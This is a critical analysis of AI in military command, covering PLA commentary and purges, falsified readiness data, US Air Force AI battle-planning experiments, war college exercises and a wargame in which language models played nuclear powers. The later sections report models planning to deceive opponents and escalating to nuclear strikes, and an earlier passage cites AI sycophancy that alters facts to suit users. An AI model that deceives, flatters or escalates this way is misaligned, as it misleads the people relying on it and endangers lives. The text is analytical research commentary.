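The newspaper's main argument, made in a 2025 article that Lim cites, is that AI cannot settle who has authority, because only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. This argument does not depend on how well the machine performs, and neither does the Western argument that a court can punish a commander but not a robot.

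More surprisingly, the newspaper of a party army defends commanders in professional terms. By Lim's count, articles that appeal to the battlefield and the chain of command outnumber those that appeal to party control by well over 20 to one. In practice, a Chinese commander shares responsibility for a unit's orders with a political officer of equal rank, according to Air University's *Building the Next Generation of Chinese Military Leaders*. Lim warns against making too much of the ratio, since professional language can serve political purposes. An officer who writes that the commander must decide may be defending officers against political interference as well as against algorithms.

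*PLA Daily* belongs to the Central Military Commission, the party body that runs the armed forces, and prints nothing without authorisation. Lim argues that the newspaper shows a position the institution has repeatedly approved and declined to revise. Readers cannot learn from it what officers privately believe.

Other approved writing gives AI a larger role. Lim finds almost no support in the newspaper for replacing commanders, but Takagi found predictions in its 2023 articles that AI would come to dominate battlefield decisions. In August 2026 InternetUA, a Ukrainian website, relayed a Bloomberg report on Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University. Writing in *China Military Science*, Zhu wanted algorithms to produce optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. Such views are compatible with the newspaper's assurance that the commander decides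 if this means only that the commander keeps formal authority while machines make most of the choices.

### The purges and the replacement thesis

On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. According to Lim, they were the last two men at the top with substantial operational experience. By August, five of the six members Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022 were gone. That left Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the military's key leadership posts have permanent holders and nearly half have interim ones.

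In March 2026 Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who had studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests, suggested in *Foreign Affairs* that AI might be meant to fill such gaps. As Lim summarises their argument, China's leaders do not fully trust the PLA's chain of command and may look to AI decision-support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Nouwens's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* also discusses using AI in command to get around possible disloyalty.

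Lim goes further, treating the purges and the interest in AI as two responses to the same problem of how Xi can control an army whose competence he doubts. Xi could probably fill the commission at a single meeting of the party's Central Committee but has not, so Lim infers that he finds the vacancies acceptable. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 Xi called for wider military use of AI and autonomous technology. If Lim is right, Xi would be relying on machines to replace people whom the army's newspaper calls irreplaceable.

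The argument is plausible, but the evidence for Xi's motive is weak. Procurement requests are good evidence of what the PLA wants to buy, but much weaker evidence of why. The PLA began work on AI command systems in 2006 and was excited about AlphaGo in 2016, well before these purges. Its lack of combat experience would explain its interest in these systems even if Xi trusted every general. The purges may have increased demand, but nobody has measured by how much.

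The known programs would not fill the gap left by the officers Xi removed. The virtual commander replaces generals only in experiments, and the battalion program advises officers many ranks lower. If the purges also put newly promoted officers in command of battalions, they would have the greatest need for the program's advice but would get the least help from it because of the cold-start problem.

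Joel Wuthnow, another analyst Lim discusses, expects the disruption to be temporary. He worries more about the late 2020s, when better-qualified commanders will have less standing to contradict Xi if he is too optimistic about a war.

### False reports as data

Lim's most original point is that a program that learns from officers' reports would base its plans on their exaggerations. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to send up only good news.

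Suppose a brigade reports 90 of its 100 vehicles as ready when only 60 are, and an operation needs 80. A staff officer who knows the brigade's commander might discount the report or call a mechanic. A planning program would approve the operation, and its precise timetable could make the false number look more reliable.

Lim applies this to tools that use readiness reports, logistics data and personnel records. A program that recognises ships in satellite images is far less affected, because nobody's career depends on what the camera records. But the tools that depend on officers' reports are the ones a leader would need to make up for weak commanders.

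*PLA Daily* writes about both AI's dependence on data and the fabrication of data. Lim found about 340 articles that link AI to training data or data quality, and the yearly number rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. The Chinese term for data fabrication appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. At the end of 2025, the Central Military Commission issued rules against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". But Lim found no suggestion in any of the articles that fear of the purges might corrupt the data that military AI depends on.

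Lim suggests that officers may see the connection but be unable to print it, because it would make Xi's own campaign the source of the corruption, or that they may not see it. He does not claim to know which, but argues that the first is bad enough, since an army cannot openly debate or train against a problem it cannot name. The PLA may have private channels for doing so, like the secret edition of *Military Thought*, in which Soviet officers complained bluntly about their computers.

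Lim goes too far when he writes that every inflated report becomes training data, because no public evidence shows which records the PLA uses to train its systems. A well-designed program might catch some of the inflated reports, for instance by comparing a brigade's reported exercises with the fuel it drew. That works only if the fuel records haven't also been falsified and someone is willing to tell a superior what the program found.

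False data could be dangerous for other countries too. Nouwens expects AI in the PLA's command system to make escalation more likely, because it is poorly understood how the PLA reaches its decisions and what data they rest on. In a crisis, a foreign government trying to interpret a Chinese move would have to guess which reports Beijing was relying on, and those reports might be false.

*China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 *PLA Daily* called for action against AI models that alter facts to suit their users' biases, which the newspaper described as a "severe threat". A frightened subordinate could send a commander an inflated report, and such a model could then produce output that supports it.

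## The US Air Force's tests of AI against human planners

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas to test how well software could plan attacks and other operations alongside its officers. It called them Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the third, 97 percent of the best program's plans were valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made. China has published nothing as specific about its virtual commander. But nearly all the DASH figures come from the organisers, in interviews or articles by Deb Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer.

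### Three decisions out of 52

The experiments follow a model that Colonel Jonathan Zall began developing in 2022. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* explains that the model divides command and control into 52 decisions in four groups: battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management. Thirteen of the decisions belong to battle management, which means directing aircraft and weapons during a fight. Each experiment in 2025 tested one of those 13.

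Suppose a Navy ship has lost its engines and is drifting towards a hostile coast while armed boats approach. Planning a response takes three decisions. The first, tested in DASH-1, is which actions against the boats would be useful, such as warning them off, jamming their radar or sinking them, excluding any that the rules of engagement forbid. The second, tested in DASH-2, is which aircraft, ship or jammer best suits each action. The third, tested in DASH-3, is what else the chosen aircraft needs, such as a tanker to refuel it, an escort, a route and a timetable. Together, these decisions produce a course of action that a commander can approve or reject.

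### DASH-1: four companies and a week of coding

In April 2025, programmers from four companies and from the Air Force squadron that hosted the event worked with American and Canadian battle managers for two weeks. According to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the battle managers first fought a simulated battle with their usual tools, then faced similar but not identical situations with the new software. An assessment team compared the two rounds.

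Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the organisers, said that crews with the software decided seven times faster on average. The programs also responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and found three times as many valid actions, and he described their errors as "on par with human error." If he meant the error rate, the programs made about three times as many mistakes as people did. For example, if a crew gave ten answers and got two wrong, a program would have given thirty and got six wrong.

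Every crew used the software only after practising on the first battle without it and helping the programmers improve their tools. Some of the gain therefore probably came from practice, though practice alone is unlikely to have made the crews seven times faster. Having half of the crews use the software first would have separated its effect from that of practice.

### DASH-2: six thousand options and a cloudy sky

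In DASH-2, which followed in late July, programs from six companies and the squadron's own programmers had to match weapons to targets. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the programs made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than crews without software, with accuracy "on par with human performance". Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

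In September, Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the organising team, gave reporters different numbers. He said people had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software had produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the software's rate at about 400 times that of the people. Claude added that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", so for the foreseeable future a person would have to check them and make the decision.

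He gave an example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. A program might choose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the sensor. Someone who hadn't checked the forecast could miss the error. Claude blamed the two-week programming schedule, which he said left no time to build in "checks and balances".

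His remarks are consistent with the claim that the programs were as accurate as people, because people's plans fail too. The published figures are harder to reconcile. Ten options is about three times as many as three, not 30 times. Three options in 16 minutes is about 11 an hour, and 6,000 is more than 500 times that. The organisers presumably counted different things or averaged over very different programs, but they have not explained which.

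A large number of options is also less useful than it sounds. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems averages 300 per problem. Henley reports that in one case 70 percent of a program's recommendations were valid, and that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 percent. At those rates, about 90 of the 300 options would be bad before the adjustment and fewer than 30 after it. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each option would need two and a half hours to check them all. In practice the officer would look at the first few, so how a program ranks its options matters far more than how many it finds.

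### DASH-3: 97 percent against 48

The third experiment, in September 2025, included British as well as American and Canadian operators. Its problems ranged from ordinary Air Force work, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, to investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a drifting ship. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, people and programs received the same briefing of about 20 pages. It included the commander's intent and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers that gave each one's probability of defeating a given target.

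Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took around 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and that 48 percent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". Colonel John Ohlund, who by then directed the organising team, said the AI programs could produce theirs in under a minute while accounting for risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces. He called them "up to 90% faster than traditional methods". The best reached 97 percent validity.

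Ohlund's two statements do not quite match. Cutting 19 minutes by 90 percent leaves 1.9 minutes, but a plan that arrives in under a minute takes about 95 percent less time or better. (If "90 percent faster" meant 1.9 times the speed, the programs would have needed ten minutes, which fits even less well.) The difference matters little for most purposes, because by either statement the programs save 17 or 18 minutes, which could decide whether a strike catches a missile launcher before it drives away.

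The 48 percent figure is a poor measure of how well experienced staffs plan. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately given people problems outside their normal training, involving space, ships and cyberspace, and an hour to solve them under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. Many forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, a problem Ohlund said the computer does not have.

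Breaking Defense points out that the scenario was new to the programs too. But the company with the best program had spent time preparing the briefing for the program to use. Its staff had "normalized all the data", Ohlund said, which meant adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written parts into a form the program could read. The time of under a minute apparently doesn't include this work. In a war, someone would have to repeat it whenever the facts changed, or build software that did it reliably.

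DASH-3 also did not test whether the companies had fixed the fault Claude described. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced its effects themselves, for instance by declaring an airfield closed. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, the false or irrelevant outputs that language models sometimes produce. Sending an infrared weapon into cloud is a different kind of error, because everything in the plan may be true even though it leaves out the cloud that would make it fail.

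First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the programs' outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew a good starting point. This is compatible with the 97 percent figure, since a valid plan can still need work, but it suggests that the judges did not require a plan to be finished.

### The best of seven

The 97 percent score in DASH-3 was the best among programs from seven teams, while the 48 percent is the figure for people in general. In an invented example where the seven programs scored 97, 80, 70, 60, 55, 50 and 40 percent, their average would be about 65, and their lead over people would be 17 points instead of 49. If the best human crew had scored 75, it would have beaten five of the seven programs. The average program may have done much better than this, but the Air Force has not released the other six scores.

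An army that plans to buy only one program has some reason to care about the best one. It would still need to retest the winner on new problems, because the top score in any contest is usually partly due to luck.

Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. If the Air Force rounded to whole numbers, its judges must have scored at least 29 plans from the best program, the fewest that can give 97 percent, and at least 21 from people. A difference as large as 28 out of 29 against 10 out of 21 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, even after allowing for the choice of the best of seven programs. This calculation overstates the evidence by treating each plan as a separate trial, since a crew that misremembers a missile's range will probably get several plans wrong for the same reason.

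The validity measure also counts every option equally, although a commander carries out only one. If a crew offers three plans and each independently has a 48 percent chance of being valid, at least one will be valid 86 percent of the time, but the commander still has to work out which. DASH-3's published results do not include how often people chose a good plan from their options, with or without a program's help. Measuring that would be closer to testing "human-machine teaming" than a contest between people and programs is.

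The Air Force has not published how many people took part in the three experiments or what made a plan "viable and tactically valid", and it has given a rough number of problems only for DASH-2. Breaking Defense reports only that the Air Force evaluated the plans, so readers can't tell whether the judges knew which plans came from machines, or whether two judges would have agreed about the same plan. Scientists from the Air Force Research Laboratory did collect data on the operators' performance and workload in DASH-2, so a proper analysis may exist. Zall told DefenseScoop, "We're not professional scientists, but we're trying to exercise the scientific method".

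### Longer chains in 2026

In May 2026 the organisers combined the three decisions in a larger experiment called MASH, with "Multi" in front of the old name. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes how one company's program recommended actions, a second ranked the weapons or other means for each, and a third added the supporting forces. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed the data between them. *Savaş alanında kararları yapay zeka mı verecek?*, in the Turkish newspaper Ekonomim, says about 100 people were involved. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends showed much faster decisions, but that the analysis was still going on (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management experiment*, 2026).

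Joining programs makes planning faster but also compounds their errors. If each of three programs is right 90 percent of the time, the whole chain is right only 73 percent of the time. Even at 97 percent for each step, a chain covering all 13 battle-management decisions would be right only about 67 percent of the time. These figures assume that the errors are independent and that neither a person nor a later step corrects them. Having a person check the plan between steps would improve the odds but slow the process.

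A Space Force officer led the crew in a further DASH round in July 2026. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that the scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement while the crew was working, and quotes Ohlund on "complex, ambiguous problems" with "no perfect answer". She gives no scores. As of early October 2026, the Air Force does not appear to have published a technical report on any of the rounds.

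### The general's part

In all three experiments of 2025, someone had already stated the problem. The briefing for DASH-3 told people and programs what the commander wanted, and the judges assessed whether each plan would work. This is staff work. In his account of MASH, Ohlund likewise compares a battle manager to "any good staff officer" who must "package the options for the general", and says the computers help prepare a better set of options.

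The drifting ship shows what a general would still have to decide. Suppose the software offers two plans that would both score as valid. One keeps fighters over the ship all night but uses the only tanker in range, so a planned raid on an enemy air base cannot go ahead. The other protects the ship with jamming alone, which lets the raid go ahead but leaves a one in five chance of losing the ship with 200 sailors aboard. A program may estimate that risk better than any officer could, but it cannot find in the spreadsheets how much danger to the crew the raid is worth unless a commander has written that down beforehand.

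Zall's model separates battle command from battle management, and none of the DASH rounds was designed to test command. Command decisions, such as choosing an aim or accepting a risk, are also much harder to score, because experienced generals would disagree about the right answer. The results therefore don't show whether machines would be good or bad at command.

According to Henley, the decision tested in DASH-1 covers which actions are "possible, permissible, and desirable". A computer can check whether an action is possible given the fuel and distance, but whether it is desirable depends on what the commander is trying to achieve, and perhaps on things the briefing left out. In a chain like MASH's, an action that the first program discards as undesirable never reaches the second, so the general may choose without knowing about it.

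### Body counts

Major Vincenzo Gallitelli of the Italian Army thinks the trouble starts with scoring plans. His *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental planner from the US Army's research laboratory that uses a language model. Officers describe the mission in text and images, and the program proposes a course of action and revises it when they object. It then simulates the plan and scores it, adding ten points for destroying enemy forces or taking key ground and subtracting ten when a friendly unit is lost or retreats. It also counts the casualties on each side.

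Suppose a plan gains ten points for each enemy unit destroyed or bridge taken, and loses ten for each friendly unit lost. A frontal attack that destroys six enemy units but loses three friendly ones scores 30. A march around the enemy that takes a bridge without a fight scores 10. A commander who needs those three units tomorrow might well prefer the bridge, even though the attack scores higher.

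Gallitelli compares this with the Vietnam War. Holding ground meant little there, so the Pentagon under Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, measured progress largely by the number of enemy dead. Units exaggerated the number to please their superiors, and even an accurate count would not have measured how long the enemy was willing to keep fighting. Gallitelli cites a later study by General Douglas Kinnard in which only 2 percent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure.

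His other example is the work of Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel and historian who tried to calculate the outcome of battles. In simplified form, Dupuy's formula for a force's combat power is

$$P = S \times V \times CEV$$

Here $S$ is the strength of a force's troops and weapons, $V$ covers circumstances such as terrain and posture, and $CEV$ is its combat effectiveness, which includes leadership, training and morale. Dupuy could estimate $CEV$ from past battles by comparing what a force achieved with what $S$ and $V$ predicted. If an army had 1.5 times its enemy's power on paper but fought as if it had only 1.2 times, its relative effectiveness was 1.2 divided by 1.5, or 0.8. A planner facing a new enemy has no past battle to use and must guess. Dupuy's formula does at least include these unmeasured qualities. Gallitelli is a little unfair to Dupuy, because he lists friction and luck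 among Dupuy's factors but then marks friction as absent in a table.

COA-GPT's score leaves out morale, and its simulation assumes that the program knows where every unit is. Gallitelli worries that commanders will come to underestimate whatever nobody has measured. The same worry applies to U.S. Air Force's *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*, which presents Zall's model as a remedy for treating war too much as an art.

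DASH's main measure, whether judges think a plan would work, is better than the body counts used in Vietnam. It doesn't reward destruction, and crews can't improve their results by reporting deaths that didn't happen. The number of options produced is much more like a body count. It is easy to collect and impressive in a briefing, but a programmer could raise it by producing copies of a plan with each take-off moved by five minutes.

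Defenders of the software can reply that human planners fail by the same measures. Officers and officials created the body count, and officers inflated it, without AI. In DASH-3, more than half of the human planners' options fell short on viability or tactics, and a good feel for morale does not make up for putting a tanker in the wrong place. Gallitelli grants that staffs seldom have time to compare more than two or three courses of action, while a program can produce dozens and depends less on the planner's experience.

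The reply is a good answer to the claim that putting a person in charge guarantees attention to what cannot be measured, but a weaker answer to the fear that fast, well-scored plans will leave less room for that attention. Zall hopes that the machine will do most of the computing and give people more time for moral decisions and creative solutions. The only hint so far comes from MASH. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that his crew had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could finish five or six in that time with the software. That gives the crew about ten minutes per tasking to check the plan and think about anything the data left out.

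## Language models in war college exercises and the question of reasoning

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two exercises from July 2025. In one, a team of officers at the US Army War College found a serious fault in a language model's plan but still struggled to give the plan up, even though they had more time to check it than the crews in MASH did. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models cannot command, because command requires a kind of reasoning that these models lack. Aaron Wilcox also co-wrote the essay that warned of "minotaur drift".

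### Two exercises in July 2025

On 18 July, officers on a course for theatre army staffs, which run the Army's part of operations across a region, played a wargame about the Pacific. One team could use Donovan, a Scale AI program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. After earlier trials, the organisers discouraged the team from using it at the start. The team asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but did not account for limited resources, which the players noticed about thirty minutes into the game. One of them still said, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost because it was slow to change the plan.

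They blame both anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears, and automation bias. The exercise cannot separate the two. The player's remark sounds like automation bias, but a team might keep a bad first draft by a confident major just as long. To test this, the War College could give the same flawed plan to twenty teams, tell half that a program wrote it and half that an officer did, and measure how long each team took to drop it.

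In the other exercise, on 1 July, students on the basic course for Army strategists had to propose American policy after an imagined Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so this group did not simply follow the machine. But neither the students nor Donovan brought up Taiwan, which the scenario did not mention. The lead facilitator said that student papers had been leaving Taiwan out since it stopped being a popular subject in the news.

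Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". They report no control group for either exercise. Donovan's model, GPT-4o, was already old, since OpenAI had released it in May 2024. The exercises show that a team can defer to a model after finding its mistake and that a model can miss a subject an instructor considers obvious, but not how often either happens.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

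The larger conclusion depends on the differences between three kinds of reasoning. Suppose the brigade defending the river also holds an old road bridge, which enemy guns have shelled at six every morning for twenty days.

Deduction derives what must be true if the premises are true. If every shelling closes the bridge for an hour, and the guns fire at six, then no convoy can cross between six and seven. Induction extends an observed pattern to new cases. If the guns have fired on twenty mornings in a row, they will probably fire tomorrow.

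On the twenty-first morning the guns are silent. Abduction is the search for the best explanation of this silence. The enemy may be short of shells, may have moved the guns, or may want the bridge intact for its own tanks. If a patrol then reports enemy engineers measuring the road on the far bank, only the last explanation accounts for both the silence and the engineers. That explanation could still be wrong, so the colonel should send scouts to check before moving the reserve.

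The argument in *AI Command and Staff* has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Command requires abduction, because commanders face situations without precedent.
2. Language models can only extend patterns in the text they learned from, which is induction.
3. Therefore language models cannot command.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. To support the first premise, Wilcox and Metcalf cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who studied command decisions from the Korean War onwards and found no meaningful pattern in them. But commanders also make many decisions that do resemble earlier ones, such as when to relieve a tired battalion. The premise is also hard to reconcile with the article's claim that officers build their judgement over a whole career, because it is hard to see what a career would teach if past decisions held no patterns at all. Wilcox and Metcalf could reply that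 experience teaches officers how to look for explanations, even if it doesn't teach them which one is right. That is a good reply, but a model might learn the same skill from the many explanations in its training text.

The second premise wrongly equates how a model learns with what it can do afterwards. A language model first learns by induction, predicting the next word in a very large collection of text. But a child who learns addition from examples can then add numbers that were not in the examples. AlphaGo's odd move against Lee Sedol likewise went beyond the human games it was trained on.

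A model given the story of the silent guns would very probably list the same explanations as the colonel. Wilcox and Metcalf could say that the model was only recombining old accounts of armies that spared bridges for their own use, but the colonel may have learned the idea from those accounts too.

Taiwan is a strange example of missing abduction. American writing about conflict with China refers to it constantly, so a system that extends patterns should have found the connection easily. The omission therefore looks more like a failure of induction, or a result of how the students worded their questions, than an inability to reason about the unknown. The facilitator's remark suggests that the students were following a pattern too, by writing about whatever had been in the news.

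### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests more directly whether models can handle unfamiliar problems. It consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning by trying things and watching what happens. This involves something like abduction, since the player must guess a rule that would explain the last few results and then test it.

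When the Foundation released the test, it reported that people could solve all of the games, while the best AI model scored about half a percent. In September it published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which reports that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7 percent with the Foundation's standard software. The model scored 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model.

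These results would have supported the second premise in March, but by September they were strong evidence against it, at least if reasoning means solving new problems, whether or not in a human way. The games were probably more familiar to GPT-6 Astra than to a person who had never seen one, because developers can practise on the sample games the Foundation has published. The gap between the two September scores also matters to an army, because it would be buying the surrounding software as well as the model.

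The results are much weaker evidence about war. A player of ARC-AGI-3 can press a button to see what it does, and a wrong guess wastes a few moves. The colonel cannot let the enemy cross the river repeatedly to learn how it crosses. The games also have fixed rules, as Go does, and nobody in them tries to mislead the player. An enemy that knew the colonel was looking for the best explanation could send engineers to measure the road as a trick.

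### Context and priorities

In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) argues that machines cannot reliably help people understand a strategic situation, let alone replace them. He starts from orientation, the step in the OODA loop that John Boyd considered central. Orientation supplies the context that gives an observation most of its meaning. For example, a colonel who noticed that the enemy's guns had gone silent would interpret the silence differently if he knew that the enemy's army was observing a religious holiday.

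Johnson also calls war non-linear, meaning that effects are not proportional to their causes. One shell that hits a hospital may change a war more than a thousand that hit trenches. The enemy also reacts, so a pattern may end because someone has noticed it. Johnson concludes that large amounts of data and "inductive machine logic" are not enough. He doubts that armies can avoid the danger by limiting AI to small tactical decisions, because the line between a machine's prediction and a person's judgement tends to blur, and a minor incident can have strategic consequences.

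This is a good argument against trusting anyone's forecasts in war, including a general's. To show that the work of understanding should be left to people, Johnson would also have to show that they do it better than machines. He wrote a few months before the release of ChatGPT, when it was more reasonable to assume that a machine had no access to culture or history. A current model has been trained on far more text about the enemy's holidays than the colonel has read, though it may still lack what the colonel learned from visiting the forward post that morning.

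Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, bases a different argument on his own use of language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) says that the hardest choices in a campaign depend on causal reasoning under uncertainty. A planner has to judge which action would cause which result, and nobody can prove the answer beforehand. Someone must then decide which aims matter most when there are not enough forces for all of them. In Denzel's view, nobody can find this priority in the data, because a commander creates it by choosing.

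The commander's headquarters prepares forces, manages an alliance and carries out policy, often at the same time. When the planners asked the models to describe its purpose, each answer was orderly and easy to defend but favoured one role at the expense of another. The planners compared where the answers failed and concluded that no single description would work. They recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own priorities.

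Denzel warns that this orderliness can hide the fact that nobody has made a necessary decision. Suppose an admiral has enough interceptors to protect either an air base or a port. A model might write a plan that discusses both at equal length and gives each half the interceptors, which is too few to save either. Better software might catch that mistake, but if the base matters more for winning the first week and the port matters more for supplying the second month, the admiral still has to choose which risk to take.

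Denzel's argument does not depend on the models being bad at reasoning, so improvements in the models weaken it less than they weaken the argument from abduction. He goes too far when he says that algorithms cannot decide what deserves priority. A program can easily rank the base above the port, but like the admiral's staff, it lacks the authority to make that ranking binding on the people who will bear the consequences. The account also comes from one planner describing his own team, and it includes no comparison group that planned without the models.

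The experience in Japan differs from the exercise of 18 July mainly in how people used the model. The War College team took one plan and defended it, whereas Denzel's planners produced several and looked for flaws in each. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, would judge people, data and models together, by whether they make the situation clearer, support sound reasoning and improve with feedback. By that standard, the failure on 18 July was the team's as well as GPT-4o's. Wilcox and Metcalf give advice that would have helped and that is sensible whether or not machines can perform abduction. They recommend that users think about the problem before asking the model, learn in training where models fail, and stop using models when they themselves no longer understand the plan.

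### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play the national leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The three models were Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

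In each turn, a model first assessed the situation, its opponent and its own abilities, then forecast the opponent's next action. Finally, it chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides chose at the same time.

The models chose their actions from 30 descriptions. Payne had placed each action on an escalation ladder and given it a number that the models could not see. Complete surrender was −95, all-out conventional war was 100, a limited nuclear strike was 450, a threat to destroy cities was 850 and an attack on the enemy's capital and population was 1,000. The side with the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won outright. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that pushed the action one to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident knew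 that the escalation was unintended.

The table summarises how the models played. In the last two rows, a game between two copies of a model counts as two appearances, so each model has 14.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
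| Actions within 50 points of the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Forecasts within 50 points of the opponent's action | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Appearances in which it reached 450 or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Appearances in which it reached 1,000 | 0% | 14% | 7% |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between games with and without a deadline. Without one, it was cautious and lost every game against the other models. When it was behind and a game was about to end, it turned to nuclear weapons and usually won. Payne suggests that its training to avoid harmful answers set a high threshold for escalation that pressure could overcome. He concedes that he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

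### Deception and reading an opponent

Claude usually kept to its signals when the stakes were low, but 70 percent of its actions between 200 and 500 on the ladder went further than it had announced. In one game it signalled that it would move nuclear weapons forward but instead threatened the enemy's cities. Payne interprets this pattern as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it.

His measure exaggerates the pattern. Conventional options are mostly ten points apart, so a model can announce border incursions (50), launch a full-scale assault (80) and still count as honest. Most nuclear options are at least 100 points apart, so going one step beyond the announced option counts as a broken signal.

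It is also doubtful that the signals could deceive anyone about the move they accompanied. According to one part of the paper, each side saw the other's signal only on the next turn, together with the action. If so, a false signal could affect a model's reputation but could not hide its current move. But this conflicts with another part, which describes signals as a way to communicate within the turn.

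The models' private reasoning is better evidence. After an accident, Gemini wrote that its opponent probably now thought it more reckless than it was, and that it would use this impression to secure its gains. To write this, Gemini had to distinguish what had happened from what its opponent believed had happened, and work out how to profit from the difference. This meets a reasonable definition of planning to deceive. However, the game encouraged deception by having the models choose a signal and an action separately, and by describing one of the two leaders as cunning and unpredictable.

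The forecasts are further evidence that the models took account of their opponents. Claude's were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Payne does not compare these errors with those of a simple forecast, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last action. A simple forecast might do nearly as well in a slow game, so the averages are hard to interpret.

The models also seriously misjudged each other. In the eleventh turn of a twelve-turn game, Claude was close to total victory and assessed that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real attack, but forecast only another threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war. An intelligence officer might recognise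 Gemini's mistake of identifying a danger and then leaving it out of the estimate.

### Why the games went nuclear

In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached 450 or higher on the escalation ladder. Payne calls this tactical nuclear use, but the count also includes threats that rank higher on the ladder, such as the threat to cities. He reports only three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the figure is probably close to the rate of actual use. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident raised its action above the level it had chosen.

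No model ever chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender, which Payne finds puzzling, but the rules explain much of it. A side that makes a concession loses ground unless its opponent concedes at least as much, while a side that escalates further than its opponent gains ground. Nuclear strikes destroy forces, but the score does not count dead civilians or ruined cities. The models are told in one scenario that success requires "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent is ready, and in another that backing down will make allies defect.

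Payne replies that the models played very differently under the same rules and descriptions, so their own tendencies must matter. This is convincing about the differences between models. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the scenario about allies, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. But the reply does not show that the models would escalate as often overall in a game with different rules, and no people played this one for comparison.

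That 40-turn game also shows why reasoning strategically is different from reasoning well. A player reasons strategically if it takes into account what the opponent wants and expects when it chooses. All three models did this, but whether they did it well depends on the aim. Payne scores the long game as a stalemate and treats GPT-5.2's caution as a weakness, but a head of government who lost a little ground and got through a crisis without a nuclear strike might call that a success. Claude had the most wins, and in 12 of its 14 appearances it reached a level that Payne counts as nuclear use.

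### People and models in the same crisis

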